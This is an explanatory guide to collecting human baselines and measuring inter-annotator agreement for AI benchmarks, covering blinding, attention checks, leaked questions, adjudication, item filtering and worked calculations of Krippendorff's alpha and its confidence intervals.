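Double annotation of a random subset saves the most money. In *Loose parts play encourages spontaneous science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) behaviours*, the researchers had several people independently code 13 of 60 recorded play sessions because video coding is slow, and acknowledged that checking all 60 would be more thorough. If a team gives a random 50 of its 200 items to a second annotator and finds three disagreements, it can expect roughly nine more among the other 150, but doesn't know where they are. If four of the 200 items are badly worded, there is about a 31% chance that the subset includes none of them. The team should also keep the annotators from knowing which items are in the subset, because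 people may take more care when they expect a check.

A partial overlap spreads the work more evenly. For *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, two researchers each scored the animals' communication in two thirds of the trials, so one third of the trials had scores from both. A third person, who did not know the study's questions or predictions, scored 15% of the trials. This extra check matters because a study's own researchers could agree partly through expecting the same result.

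### Blind answers and attentive annotators

Annotators work blind when they can't see their partner's answers, the answer key or a model's answer to the same item. Staff running the sessions can also give answers away through a hint or a change of tone. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by withholding the answers from the people who collected the data, except for two benchmarks whose answers were already public.

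A test that isn't blind can produce a very high agreement figure. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark about judgment in long tasks, showed reviewers pairs of options and then disclosed the outcome. After that, 170 of the 172 judgments with a clear preference (98.8%) supported the benchmark's label. This shows that the reviewers found the label acceptable once they knew the outcome, but not that they would have chosen the same option beforehand.

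Independent answers are of little use if bored volunteers or hurried paid workers don't read the questions. Kawarada and colleagues included dummy scenarios with instructions to choose a particular option, and excluded all answers from anyone who failed these attention checks. With three options, a person who clicks at random has a 1 in 3 chance of passing one check, but only a 1 in 27 chance of passing three. Attention checks don't replace supervision, because a worker using a chatbot would pass them all.

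These checks also help to explain low agreement. Seven workers judged each of the 1,200 scenarios in *GAIN*, and alpha was only 0.11. Because the checks had removed inattentive workers, real differences of opinion are a more likely explanation than random clicking. Three other workers had rated how plausible the scenarios were, with an alpha of 0.78, which is further evidence that people could understand the scenarios and still disagree about what to do.

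### Questions that annotators can find online

If annotators can use the web, they may find the test itself. Zhang and colleagues gave each benchmark a code name to make this harder, but a few participants still found questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. The full questions for both were public. Zhang and colleagues also told the group without AI to use a search mode that leaves out AI summaries.

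The researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more for the other benchmarks. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. Zhang and colleagues are confident that people complied, since most participants on the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for a high score. That removes the financial motive to look up answers, although some people will do it because they want to be right.

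Suppose 20 of the 200 questions are online with their answers, and annotators would otherwise score 60%. If every annotator copies all 20 answers, the score rises to 64%. Agreement rises too, as it does when both annotators use the same chatbot. Before the test, researchers can search for a distinctive phrase from each question and set aside any questions they find online. If they discover a leak later, they can report the score with and without the exposed questions.

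### Agreement first, discussion afterwards

When both annotators have finished, the researchers save a dated, read-only copy of the answers. They compute alpha from this copy and make any later corrections, even of obvious slips, in a second one.

Agreement should come from the written instructions, as Artstein argues, and discussion between annotators can raise alpha without making the instructions any clearer. Suppose the two annotators match on 160 of the 200 questions, then discuss the other 40 and settle 36 of them, so that 196 answers match. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, alpha rises from about 0.73 to about 0.97. A new pair using the same instructions would probably match on about 160 questions before any discussion.

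Once two annotators have discussed an item, their answers are no longer independent. One may have persuaded the other with a good argument, or merely by being more senior or more stubborn, and the final answers don't show which.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how AI systems that control robots respond to risk, correctly measured agreement before the annotators reached a consensus. Two experts independently judged 400 responses, and agreement beyond chance between their initial judgments was at least 0.97 on every part of the judgment. Their later consensus served as the reference for testing AI judges.

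Computing agreement before resolving disagreements matters more when annotators agree less. For *Who is placed, heard, and seen?*, a study of school choirs and marching bands in Ghana, two researchers independently coded some of the same observations, reviewed their disagreements against the manual, and used the consensus in their analysis. Agreement before the review was 0.88 for the gender of a pupil who received feedback but only 0.65 for teasing. Readers can see from these figures that teasing was harder to identify. They couldn't have seen this if the researchers had computed agreement from the consensus codes, because agreement would have been perfect for every category.

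The human score for two people working alone should exclude adjudicated answers. Researchers who want to know how well a pair performs after discussion can report that score separately.

### What a second annotator adds, and when to pay for a third

If a question has exactly one correct answer and two annotators answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. A disagreement can also reveal that an item has two defensible answers, or that the annotators read an instruction differently. With a single annotator, these problems stay hidden unless somebody checks the answers against a reliable key.

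The disagreement doesn't show who made the error, and an error that both annotators make produces no disagreement. Suppose each annotator is right on 90% of the 200 four-option questions, and they make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on about 162 questions, they will disagree on about 37, and they will share a wrong answer on fewer than one. Real mistakes are rarely this independent, because a misleading question leads people to the same wrong option. If both annotators choose the same wrong option on ten questions, all ten count as agreements and nobody adjudicates them. When the annotators agree with each other but not with the key, researchers should therefore check the key as well as the annotators' answer.

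A third annotator is most useful when the researchers are making an answer key. The third person can answer only the 37 disputed questions, which costs less than a fifth as much as a third complete set. If that person is also right 90% of the time, a two-to-one majority will give the correct answer on about 32 of the 37 and a wrong one on about one. All three people will give different answers on the remaining four. These figures are optimistic because disputed questions are usually harder than average. If the disputes require specialist knowledge to settle, an expert is a better choice than another annotator of the same kind.

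If the benchmark already has a trustworthy answer key, it doesn't need a third person to settle disagreements. The money would be better spent on having the third person answer the whole test or a random sample of it, which would show how much the score depends on the first two people. When the same two people answer every item, a random sample also helps to explain their disagreements. If the third person agrees with one of them on 95% of the sample and with the other on only 80%, the second probably reads the instructions differently.

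### More items or more people per item

A team that can pay for 400 answers could put 400 questions to one person each, or 200 questions to two people each. For estimating an average score, the wider spread is better. If *N* is the number of items and *K* the number of annotators per item, the variance of the average is approximately

a/N + b/(NK),

where *a* is the variation between easy and hard items and *b* is the variation between people's answers to the same item. With the total *NK* fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as *N* grows.

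The loss of precision from using two annotators per question may be small, though. Suppose everyone can answer half of the questions and 60% of people can answer each of the others. Average accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for 400 questions answered once and 2.2 points for 200 questions answered twice. The second design also lets the team measure agreement between annotators, which is impossible with one answer per question.

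Research on rankings supports the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how consistently human ratings rank AI systems. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The data contained only three ratings per item, so the comparison couldn't cover large groups of raters per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested larger groups of annotators in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Using patterns from five sets of human labels, they simulated one model whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and another with added noise. They then tried between one and 500 annotators per item to find the smallest number of annotations needed to tell the two models apart reliably.

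The result depended on the scoring metric. Accuracy here measures how often a model matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full spread of the model's answers with that of the human answers, so a model scores badly if it always answers "toxic" when people are split 60 to 40.

| Human labels | Accuracy: total annotations (per item) | Total variation: total annotations (per item) |
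|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two annotators per item were best for accuracy in four of the five cases, but more than ten were necessary when the score depended on the spread of opinion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five annotators are often not enough. That is good advice for benchmarks on subjects like offensiveness, where the share of people who object is part of the answer, but it doesn't justify assigning ten people to every arithmetic question.

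The small totals in the right-hand column need caution because they cover very few items. A thousand annotations at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover a single tweet. The simulation draws all its items from one statistical distribution, so a small sample can't miss a whole topic, but a real benchmark with eight comments would miss most topics. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

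Later work suggests that tests may need even more annotators per item. A simple simulation treats each answer as if it came from a new person, but a real annotator who finds one joke offensive may find most jokes offensive. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of annotators for one scoring method rose from 40 to 100 per chatbot conversation and from nine to 20 per comment in the toxicity data.

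Large groups can produce a stable result even when individuals hardly agree. In *TasteBench*, a benchmark on the taste of sustainable foods, alpha between the tasters was 0.077. When the researchers split the panel in half and compared the pooled rankings, reliability was 0.825. Averaging across the panel largely cancelled out individual preferences, which averaging two tasters could not have done.

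### Discussion in pairs on TASTE

Discussion can also be part of the measurement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The task has no answer key, so they looked for cases where experienced researchers agree. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for them to judge, three for each of 45 prompts.

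For each prompt, four researchers working alone scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five prompts, or six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent 60 minutes discussing its disagreements on those five prompts. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores but did not have to agree with their partner.

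Baig and colleagues measured success by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the opposing pair, who had judged the same proposals but taken no part in the researcher's conversation with their partner. They did not use agreement between partners, who had just spent an hour influencing each other. If a preference came only from a persuasive partner, the opposing pair would have no particular reason to share it.

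| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The reported improvement from 53% to 68% appears only when discussion is combined with the restriction to strong confidence. Discussion alone lowered agreement slightly, to 49%, and selecting confident judgments without discussion raised it only to 59%. The figures for strong confidence come from about 60 to 75 comparisons each, so their margins of error are around 12 points, and the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance. Discussion also gave people more time with the proposals, so a fairer test would give some of the researchers the same extra hour to think alone.

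The recorded discussions help to explain why talking had a mixed effect. Some of the disagreements came from problems that a conversation can fix. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Other disagreements came from differences that people can explain to each other without resolving them. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and in 21% they disagreed about how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter.

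Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the label. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Estimated human agreement with these labels is 77%, based on 85 pairs (the other seven were ties). Many pairs combined proposals from different prompts, and often nobody in the opposing groups had scored both. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. Since researchers may use the scale differently, this method probably understates agreement a little. When a single researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but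 that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. Other ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave figures between 70% and 82%.

The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, while four supplied none. A model that scores well on *TASTE* has mostly learned to predict the firm opinions of those two people, although other researchers usually share them.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Six minutes alone with a proposal and about four more discussing it is little time to judge a research project. Web searches might also have prevented some of the disagreements about earlier work.

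### What filtering does to a benchmark

Removing disputed items changes what a benchmark measures. Suppose two annotators answer 200 questions, agreeing on 98% of the 150 easy ones and 60% of the 50 hard ones. They match on 177 questions, or 88.5%. If the researchers delete the other 23, agreement rises to 100%, and the share of hard questions falls from 25% to 17%. The new figure doesn't measure the quality of the annotators or the instructions, because deleting every disagreement would produce 100% with any pair.

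In *The Tasteful Agent*, one filter keeps a question only if every AI judge selects the labelled option, so every judge scores 100% on the released questions.

Baig and colleagues used less circular filters. They selected pairs by the confidence and scores of the researcher who set the label, without looking at whether the opposing pair agreed, so the 77% could have been much lower. However, they justified the filters by their effect on agreement in the same data, so a new group of researchers might agree less often.

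The filter also means that a score on *TASTE* measures only how well a model recognises clear preferences between proposals that at least one researcher considers far apart in quality. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% on these pairs. The score doesn't measure how well a model chooses between proposals of similar quality, on which the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

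High agreement may even mean that the remaining items are too easy. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), which describes a benchmark on visual craft, warns that near-perfect agreement between its experts may reflect obvious contrasts between good and bad work. In the first round of its data, two trivial strategies that required no judgment of craft scored 95.6% and 91.2%. It recommends publishing such checks next to every accuracy figure.

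Filtering makes sense when a disputed item is faulty, for instance when its wording is ambiguous and the benchmark is supposed to have one right answer per question. It is harder to defend when people disagree for good reasons. Kawarada and colleagues kept all their scenarios and compared the share of people who chose each action with the share of model responses that did. Researchers who filter can also publish the original items and compute alpha on the full set. In the example, they would report 88.5% agreement on 200 questions and explain why they removed 23.

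## Computing Krippendorff's alpha

Once the researchers have saved both annotators' original answers, they can compute Krippendorff's alpha from a table of the options chosen for each item. They don't need the answer key.

Alpha comes from content analysis, in which trained readers sort material such as newspaper articles into categories so that researchers can count the items in each. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced alpha in 1970.

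### From a table of answers to alpha

The formula is

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>.

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between the annotators. D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all their answers across the items. Alpha is 1 if the annotators never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as the shuffled answers would, and negative if they disagree more often.

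*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) derives both quantities from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs within an item. Each item with two answers is counted twice, once in each order. If one annotator chose A and the other B, the item adds 1 to the A–B cell and 1 to the B–A cell. If both chose A, it adds 2 to the A–A cell.

In the 200-question example, the annotators chose the same option on 194 questions and different options on six. Suppose that each of the four options makes up 100 of the 400 answers, and that the disagreements were A against B twice, and A against C, A against D, B against C and B against D once each. The coincidence matrix is then:

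| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The formulas for the two disagreements use these symbols:

- *c* and *k* stand for any two options, which may be the same.
- o<sub>ck</sub> is the number in row *c* and column *k* of the matrix.
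- n<sub>c</sub> is the total of row *c*, which is the number of times the annotators chose option *c*. Likewise, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of times they chose *k*.
- *n* is the total number of answers in the matrix, here 400.
- δ<sub>ck</sub>² is the size of the difference between *c* and *k*. For options with no order, such as A to D, it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different.

The observed disagreement is

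D<sub>o</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> o<sub>ck</sub> δ<sub>ck</sub>².

The diagonal cells hold matches, which don't count as disagreement. The other cells add up to 12, so D<sub>o</sub> = 12/400 = 0.03. With two annotators and unordered options, D<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which they disagree (6 out of 200).

The expected disagreement is

D<sub>e</sub> = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>c</sub> n<sub>k</sub> δ<sub>ck</sub>².

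To see where n(n − 1) comes from, imagine writing each of the 400 answers on a slip of paper and putting the slips in a bag. You draw one slip, keep it out, and draw another. There are 400 possibilities for the first draw and 399 for the next, so there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 possible draws. In 100 × 100 of them, the first slip is an A and the next is a B. There are 12 such ordered combinations of different options, so

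D<sub>e</sub> = 12 × 10,000 / 159,600 = 0.752.

The annotators disagreed on 3% of the questions and would have disagreed on about 75% if their answers had been shuffled, so α = 1 − 0.03/0.752 = 0.96.

Dividing by n² instead would mean putting the first slip back, so an answer could be paired with itself. Such a pair always matches, which makes the expected disagreement too small. With 400 answers, this would only lower D<sub>e</sub> from 0.752 to 0.750, but the effect is larger in small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers each mark ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, and in total they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Alpha is 0.095, but dividing by n² would give 0.048.

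### The same answers marked right or wrong

The researchers can also mark the 400 answers against the key and compute alpha from the marks. Suppose both annotators were right on 190 questions, both chose the same wrong option on four, and only one was right on the remaining six. They gave 386 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 96.5%. The new coincidence matrix has only two categories:

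| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 380 | 6 | 386 |
| Wrong | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 386 | 14 | 400 |

The observed disagreement is still 12/400 = 0.03, but the expected disagreement falls to

D<sub>e</sub> = 2 × 386 × 14 / (400 × 399) = 0.068.

Alpha is now 1 − 0.03/0.068 = 0.56, even though nobody changed an answer. It fell because "right" is by far the more common mark, so even shuffled marks would differ on only about 7% of the questions.

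The 0.96 measures how consistently the annotators chose the same options, and the 0.56 measures how much their mistakes overlapped. If the six questions that only one annotator missed split evenly between them, each annotator missed seven questions, four of them in common. Two people who each missed seven of 200 questions at random would share about 0.2 mistakes on average, so four shared mistakes suggest that those questions are unusually hard or misleading, or that the answer key is wrong.

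The two alphas can move apart while accuracy stays the same. In each row below, both annotators miss seven questions and score 96.5%, and the four options remain about equally common:

| Where the mistakes fall | Alpha for options | Alpha for right or wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| All on different questions | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Four on the same questions, with the same wrong options | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| All seven on the same questions, with the same wrong options | 1.00 | 1.00 |

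Researchers who compare people with AI models call this kind of agreement error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures it by applying Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha, to right and wrong marks. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa by imagining two test-takers with the same accuracy, one of whom copies the other's marks on some questions and performs independently on the rest. Kappa then equals the proportion copied. The annotators in the example have a kappa of about 0.56, so their marks are as similar as if one had copied the other's on about 56% of the questions. This doesn't mean that either annotator copied, because a shared misunderstanding produces the same pattern.

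Careful annotators can still get a low value for right and wrong marks. Klein and colleagues prove that if one person gets everything right, kappa is 0 whatever the other person scores. Two annotators who score 100% and 97% would therefore appear unrelated by this measure. Kappa also varies widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81 across 45 pairs in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares how people and vision models group parts of an image. One pair is therefore weak evidence of how similar other people's mistakes would be.

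Researchers should report alpha for the chosen options when they want to show that other annotators would probably give the same answers, such as when drafting an answer key or testing instructions. Alpha for right and wrong marks is useful for checking whether people fail the same items as each other, or whether a model fails the items that people fail. It requires a trustworthy key, and it treats two different wrong options as a match. In either case, the human score is the 96.5%, and researchers should state which answers or marks they used for alpha. A reader who saw only "alpha = 0.56" could easily mistake it for a sign of poor work.

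### Missing answers and changing pairs

Alpha does not require the same people to answer every item. The table below shows three annotators' answers to six items, and a dash means the annotator did not answer that item.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Carla | Answers | Added to the coincidence matrix |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | 2 | A–A: 2 |
| 2 | B | – | B | 2 | B–B: 2 |
| 3 | – | C | A | 2 | A–C: 1, C–A: 1 |
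| 4 | A | A | B | 3 | A–A: 1, A–B: 1, B–A: 1 |
| 5 | C | – | – | 1 | Nothing |
| 6 | – | B | B | 2 | B–B: 2 |

Item 5 drops out because there is no other answer to compare with Ana's. Item 4 has three answers, which form six ordered pairs (two A–A, two A–B and two B–A). The researchers divide these counts by the number of answers minus one, here 2, so the item adds a total of 3 to the matrix. Without this division, an item with three answers would count as much as three items with two answers each.

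The matrix contains 11 answers, of which five are A, five are B and one is C. The cells for different answers add up to 4, so D<sub>o</sub> = 4/11 = 0.364. The expected disagreement is

D<sub>e</sub> = 2 × (5 × 5 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 1) / (11 × 10) = 0.636,

and alpha is 1 − 0.364/0.636 = 0.43. Six items are far too few for a real study, but the calculation is the same for 200.

The calculation does not use the annotators' identities, so the pairs can change from item to item. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on removing sensitive text from documents, uses alpha because different parts of its documents had different numbers of annotators. The pooled figure does not show who disagrees most, so researchers with rotating pairs still need to count each annotator's disagreements.

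Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested how missing answers affect alpha. They simulated three studies of 100 items with five or ten annotators, then deleted answers at random. With half the answers deleted, alpha was off by less than 1% on average. Fleiss's kappa, which they could compute only from items with no missing answers, was off by more than 20%.

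Annotators rarely skip items at random. If they leave the hardest questions blank, alpha describes only the easier ones and will usually be too high. Treating "I don't know" as missing data causes a similar problem, because it removes the disagreement when one annotator chooses "I don't know" and the other chooses B. Researchers should decide in advance whether "I don't know" counts as an answer and report how often annotators chose it.

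### Near misses and large disagreements

If two people grade an essay as "good" and "fair", they disagree less than if they grade it as "good" and "poor". The formula accounts for this with the difference function, δ<sub>ck</sub>².

| Type of answer | Example | Difference function |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (named categories without an order) | Options A to D | 0 if *c* = *k*, otherwise 1 |
| Ordinal (ranks with no fixed distance between them) | Poor, fair, good | (n<sub>c</sub> + … + n<sub>k</sub> − (n<sub>c</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>)/2)² |
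| Interval (numbers with equal steps) | Temperature in degrees Celsius | (*c* − *k*)² |

The sum in the ordinal function counts the answers at every rank from *c* to *k*, so two ranks are further apart if annotators often used the ranks between them.

Suppose two annotators grade ten written answers. They agree on eight: two poor, three fair and three good. They grade one of the others as poor and fair, and the last one as fair and good. Among the 20 grades, "poor" occurs five times, "fair" eight times and "good" seven times. The ordinal differences are

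- poor and fair: (5 + 8 − 13/2)² = 6.5² = 42.25
- fair and good: (8 + 7 − 15/2)² = 7.5² = 56.25
- poor and good: (5 + 8 + 7 − 12/2)² = 14² = 196.

The disagreements are then

D<sub>o</sub> = 2 × (42.25 + 56.25) / 20 = 9.85

D<sub>e</sub> = 2 × (5 × 8 × 42.25 + 8 × 7 × 56.25 + 5 × 7 × 196) / (20 × 19) = 61.58,

and alpha is 0.84. If the researchers ignored the order of the grades and used the nominal function, alpha would be 0.71.

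If the annotators had split between "poor" and "good" on both disputed answers, nominal alpha would still be 0.71, since they would still match on eight of the ten. Ordinal alpha would fall to 0.45, because both disagreements would be as large as the scale allows.

The choice can change a study's conclusion. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer samples. The pathologists recorded the rate at which tumour cells were dividing on a ten-level scale, for which nominal alpha was 0.20 and ordinal alpha was 0.81. They seldom chose the same level, but they usually chose nearby ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a four-level scale from sure loser to likely winner. Treating the levels as unordered lowered alpha from 0.76 to 0.48.

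Researchers should choose the difference function based on the type of answer, before they see which function gives the highest alpha. Multiple-choice questions need the nominal function. If researchers enter A to D as the numbers 1 to 4 and leave the software on its interval setting, a disagreement between A and D counts nine times as much as one between A and B.

They should also check how the software defines "ordinal". *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes a package for the statistical program R whose ordinal function treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart. This is the same as the interval function in the table above, so its results can differ from those of Krippendorff's ordinal function.

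### How alpha compares with other coefficients

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. The last column below shows each coefficient's value for this example.

| Measure | Assumption about chance | Number of annotators | Missing answers | Example |
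|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Raw agreement | None | Two; averaged over pairs if there are more | Leaves out items with fewer than two answers | 0.700 |
| Scott's pi | Both annotators use the categories at the same, pooled rates | Two | Leaves out incomplete items | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator uses the categories at their own rates | Two, the same pair throughout | Leaves out incomplete items | 0.348 |
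| Fleiss's kappa | All annotators use the categories at the same, pooled rates | Two or more, the same number for each item | Leaves out incomplete items | 0.341 |
| Intraclass correlation, one-way | Scores are numbers; the usual model assumes normal distributions | Two or more | Can use items with different numbers of scores | Not suitable |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, without pairing an answer with itself | Two or more, and the number can vary | Uses every item with at least two answers | 0.344 |

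Raw agreement is easy to understand and worth reporting next to alpha, but it is a poor basis for comparing studies because chance agreement depends on the number of options. Two annotators who guess will match on half the items when there are two equally common options, and on a quarter when there are four.

Fleiss's kappa shares a name with Cohen's kappa but extends Scott's pi to more than two people. For nominal answers with nothing missing, pi and Fleiss's kappa differ from alpha only in dividing by n² where alpha divides by n(n − 1), so the difference shrinks as the number of answers, n, grows. In 81 simulated scenarios with 50 to 200 items, Zapf and colleagues found that the true values of alpha and Fleiss's kappa differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

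A more important difference is that Cohen's kappa can rise when annotators say yes at different rates, even if they agree no more often. Suppose two annotators answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They both say yes on 30, both say no on 30, and disagree on 40. If each says yes on half of the disputed questions, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are both 0.20. If one annotator says yes on all 40, pi is still 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31. The annotators now say yes at very different rates (70% and 30%), which lowers the chance agreement in kappa's formula, so the same 60 matches produce a higher score.

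Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw, since a consistent difference between two people is a sign of unreliable data. Artstein and Poesio find it less paradoxical. In their view, kappa measures agreement beyond chance for the two people who did the work, while pi and alpha concern any two people who might have done it, so the choice depends on the researcher's purpose. Alpha usually suits a human baseline better, because the annotators stand for a larger group and the researchers want to know whether others would answer the same way.

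*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, instead recommends Cohen's kappa when two fixed raters put every item into a named category. According to the paper, the general form of alpha is necessary only when ratings are missing or the number of raters varies. The choice makes almost no difference in the 200-question example, where all the chance-corrected coefficients are about 0.96. Alpha's practical advantage is that the researchers can keep using it if an annotator skips questions or a third person joins.

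The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. In its one-way form, it is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

variation between items / (variation between items + variation between answers to the same item).

If annotators give almost the same score to each essay but very different scores to different essays, the share is close to 1. Artstein and Poesio show that with the interval function, D<sub>o</sub> is twice the variance within items and D<sub>e</sub> is twice the total variance. Interval alpha therefore estimates the same quantity as the one-way intraclass correlation, and the two are nearly identical in large samples. The intraclass correlation has other versions, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, warns that results depend on which model researchers choose.

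### A confidence interval for alpha

The 200 questions are usually a sample of the questions the benchmark could have contained. Another 200 would have produced a somewhat different alpha, and a confidence interval gives a range for this uncertainty. No simple formula describes how alpha varies between samples, so researchers normally use the bootstrap, a method that creates imitation samples from the real one:

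1. Put all 200 items in a list, each with both of its answers.
2. Draw 200 items at random, returning each to the list before the next draw. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute alpha for the new sample, including both D<sub>o</sub> and D<sub>e</sub>.
4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

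The interval runs from about 0.93 to 0.99 for the options in the example, and from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for right and wrong marks. The second interval is wide because it depends on only ten questions, the four that both annotators missed and the six that only one missed. Klein and colleagues found similar problems in simulations of error consistency. When the true value was 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and it was wider for people who got nearly everything right.

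In the second step, researchers have to keep each item's answers together, because drawing the 400 answers separately would break up the pairs whose agreement they want to measure. When items come in groups, such as five questions about the same passage, researchers should draw whole groups, because an annotator who misreads the passage may get all five wrong.

*Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) recommends a different procedure, which draws individual pairs of answers and keeps the original D<sub>e</sub> throughout, on the grounds that it is generally more stable than D<sub>o</sub>. Later tests showed that the resulting intervals are too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies, but when Zapf and colleagues simulated studies with 100 items, Krippendorff's intervals typically contained it in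 about 60%. Intervals made by drawing whole items and recomputing everything contained it in close to 95%, especially with 200 items.

Keeping D<sub>e</sub> fixed is a problem even if the researchers draw whole items, because D<sub>e</sub> is also estimated from the sample and treating it as known leaves out part of the uncertainty. Hughes (2021) drew whole items with D<sub>e</sub> fixed and reported good results, but Hughes (2022) rejected this approach in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*.

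Hughes also found that recomputing D<sub>e</sub> is not enough with very few items. In simulations with 4 to 16 items, the intervals were still too narrow because samples drawn from so few items contain many duplicates. Hughes recommends the jackknife instead, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes. For a set of 12 items from Krippendorff's work, the bootstrap with a fixed D<sub>e</sub> gave an interval of 0.46 to 1.00, while the jackknife gave 0.23 to 0.95. For 47 scans graded by two radiologists, the intervals were much closer, at 0.944 to 0.984 and 0.933 to 0.983 respectively. With 200 items, the ordinary bootstrap of whole items is adequate unless nearly all the answers fall into one category.

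Software packages use different methods, so researchers should name the package they use. KALPHA, an add-on for the statistical programs SPSS and SAS, uses Krippendorff's procedure. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) presents a free website that repeatedly draws whole items and recomputes alpha each time. The website runs in the user's browser and does not send the data elsewhere, which is useful if the benchmark's questions are confidential.

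None of these intervals covers the choice of annotators, because every imitation sample contains answers from the same two people.

### When alpha is undefined

If every answer in the data is the same, both D<sub>o</sub> and D<sub>e</sub> are 0, and computing alpha would require dividing 0 by 0. This happens if two annotators answer "no" to every question, or if the researchers code answers as right or wrong and both annotators get everything right. Krippendorff sets alpha to 0 by convention in this case. The annotators agreed completely, but the data don't show whether they could have told different items apart. It is clearer to report that alpha is undefined and raw agreement is 100%.

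When all answers but one are the same, alpha is defined but uninformative. If two annotators give 399 "no" answers and one "yes", D<sub>o</sub> and D<sub>e</sub> are both 2/400, so alpha is 0 even though the annotators agree on 199 of 200 questions. Alpha also can't be computed if no item has more than one answer.

The bootstrap fails when alpha is exactly 1, because every bootstrap sample also has perfect agreement. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, which overstates the certainty. The rule of three, a standard approximation, gives a more realistic limit. If there are no disagreements on 200 items, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%. With four equally common options, that corresponds to an alpha of about 0.98.

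## What a near-perfect alpha shows and what it does not

The two annotators in the 200-question example chose the same option on 194 questions, which gave an alpha of 0.96. This supports only the conclusion that, on these questions and with these instructions, swapping one annotator's answers for the other's would make little difference. Only 3% of the answers would change, and the two scores can differ by at most three percentage points.

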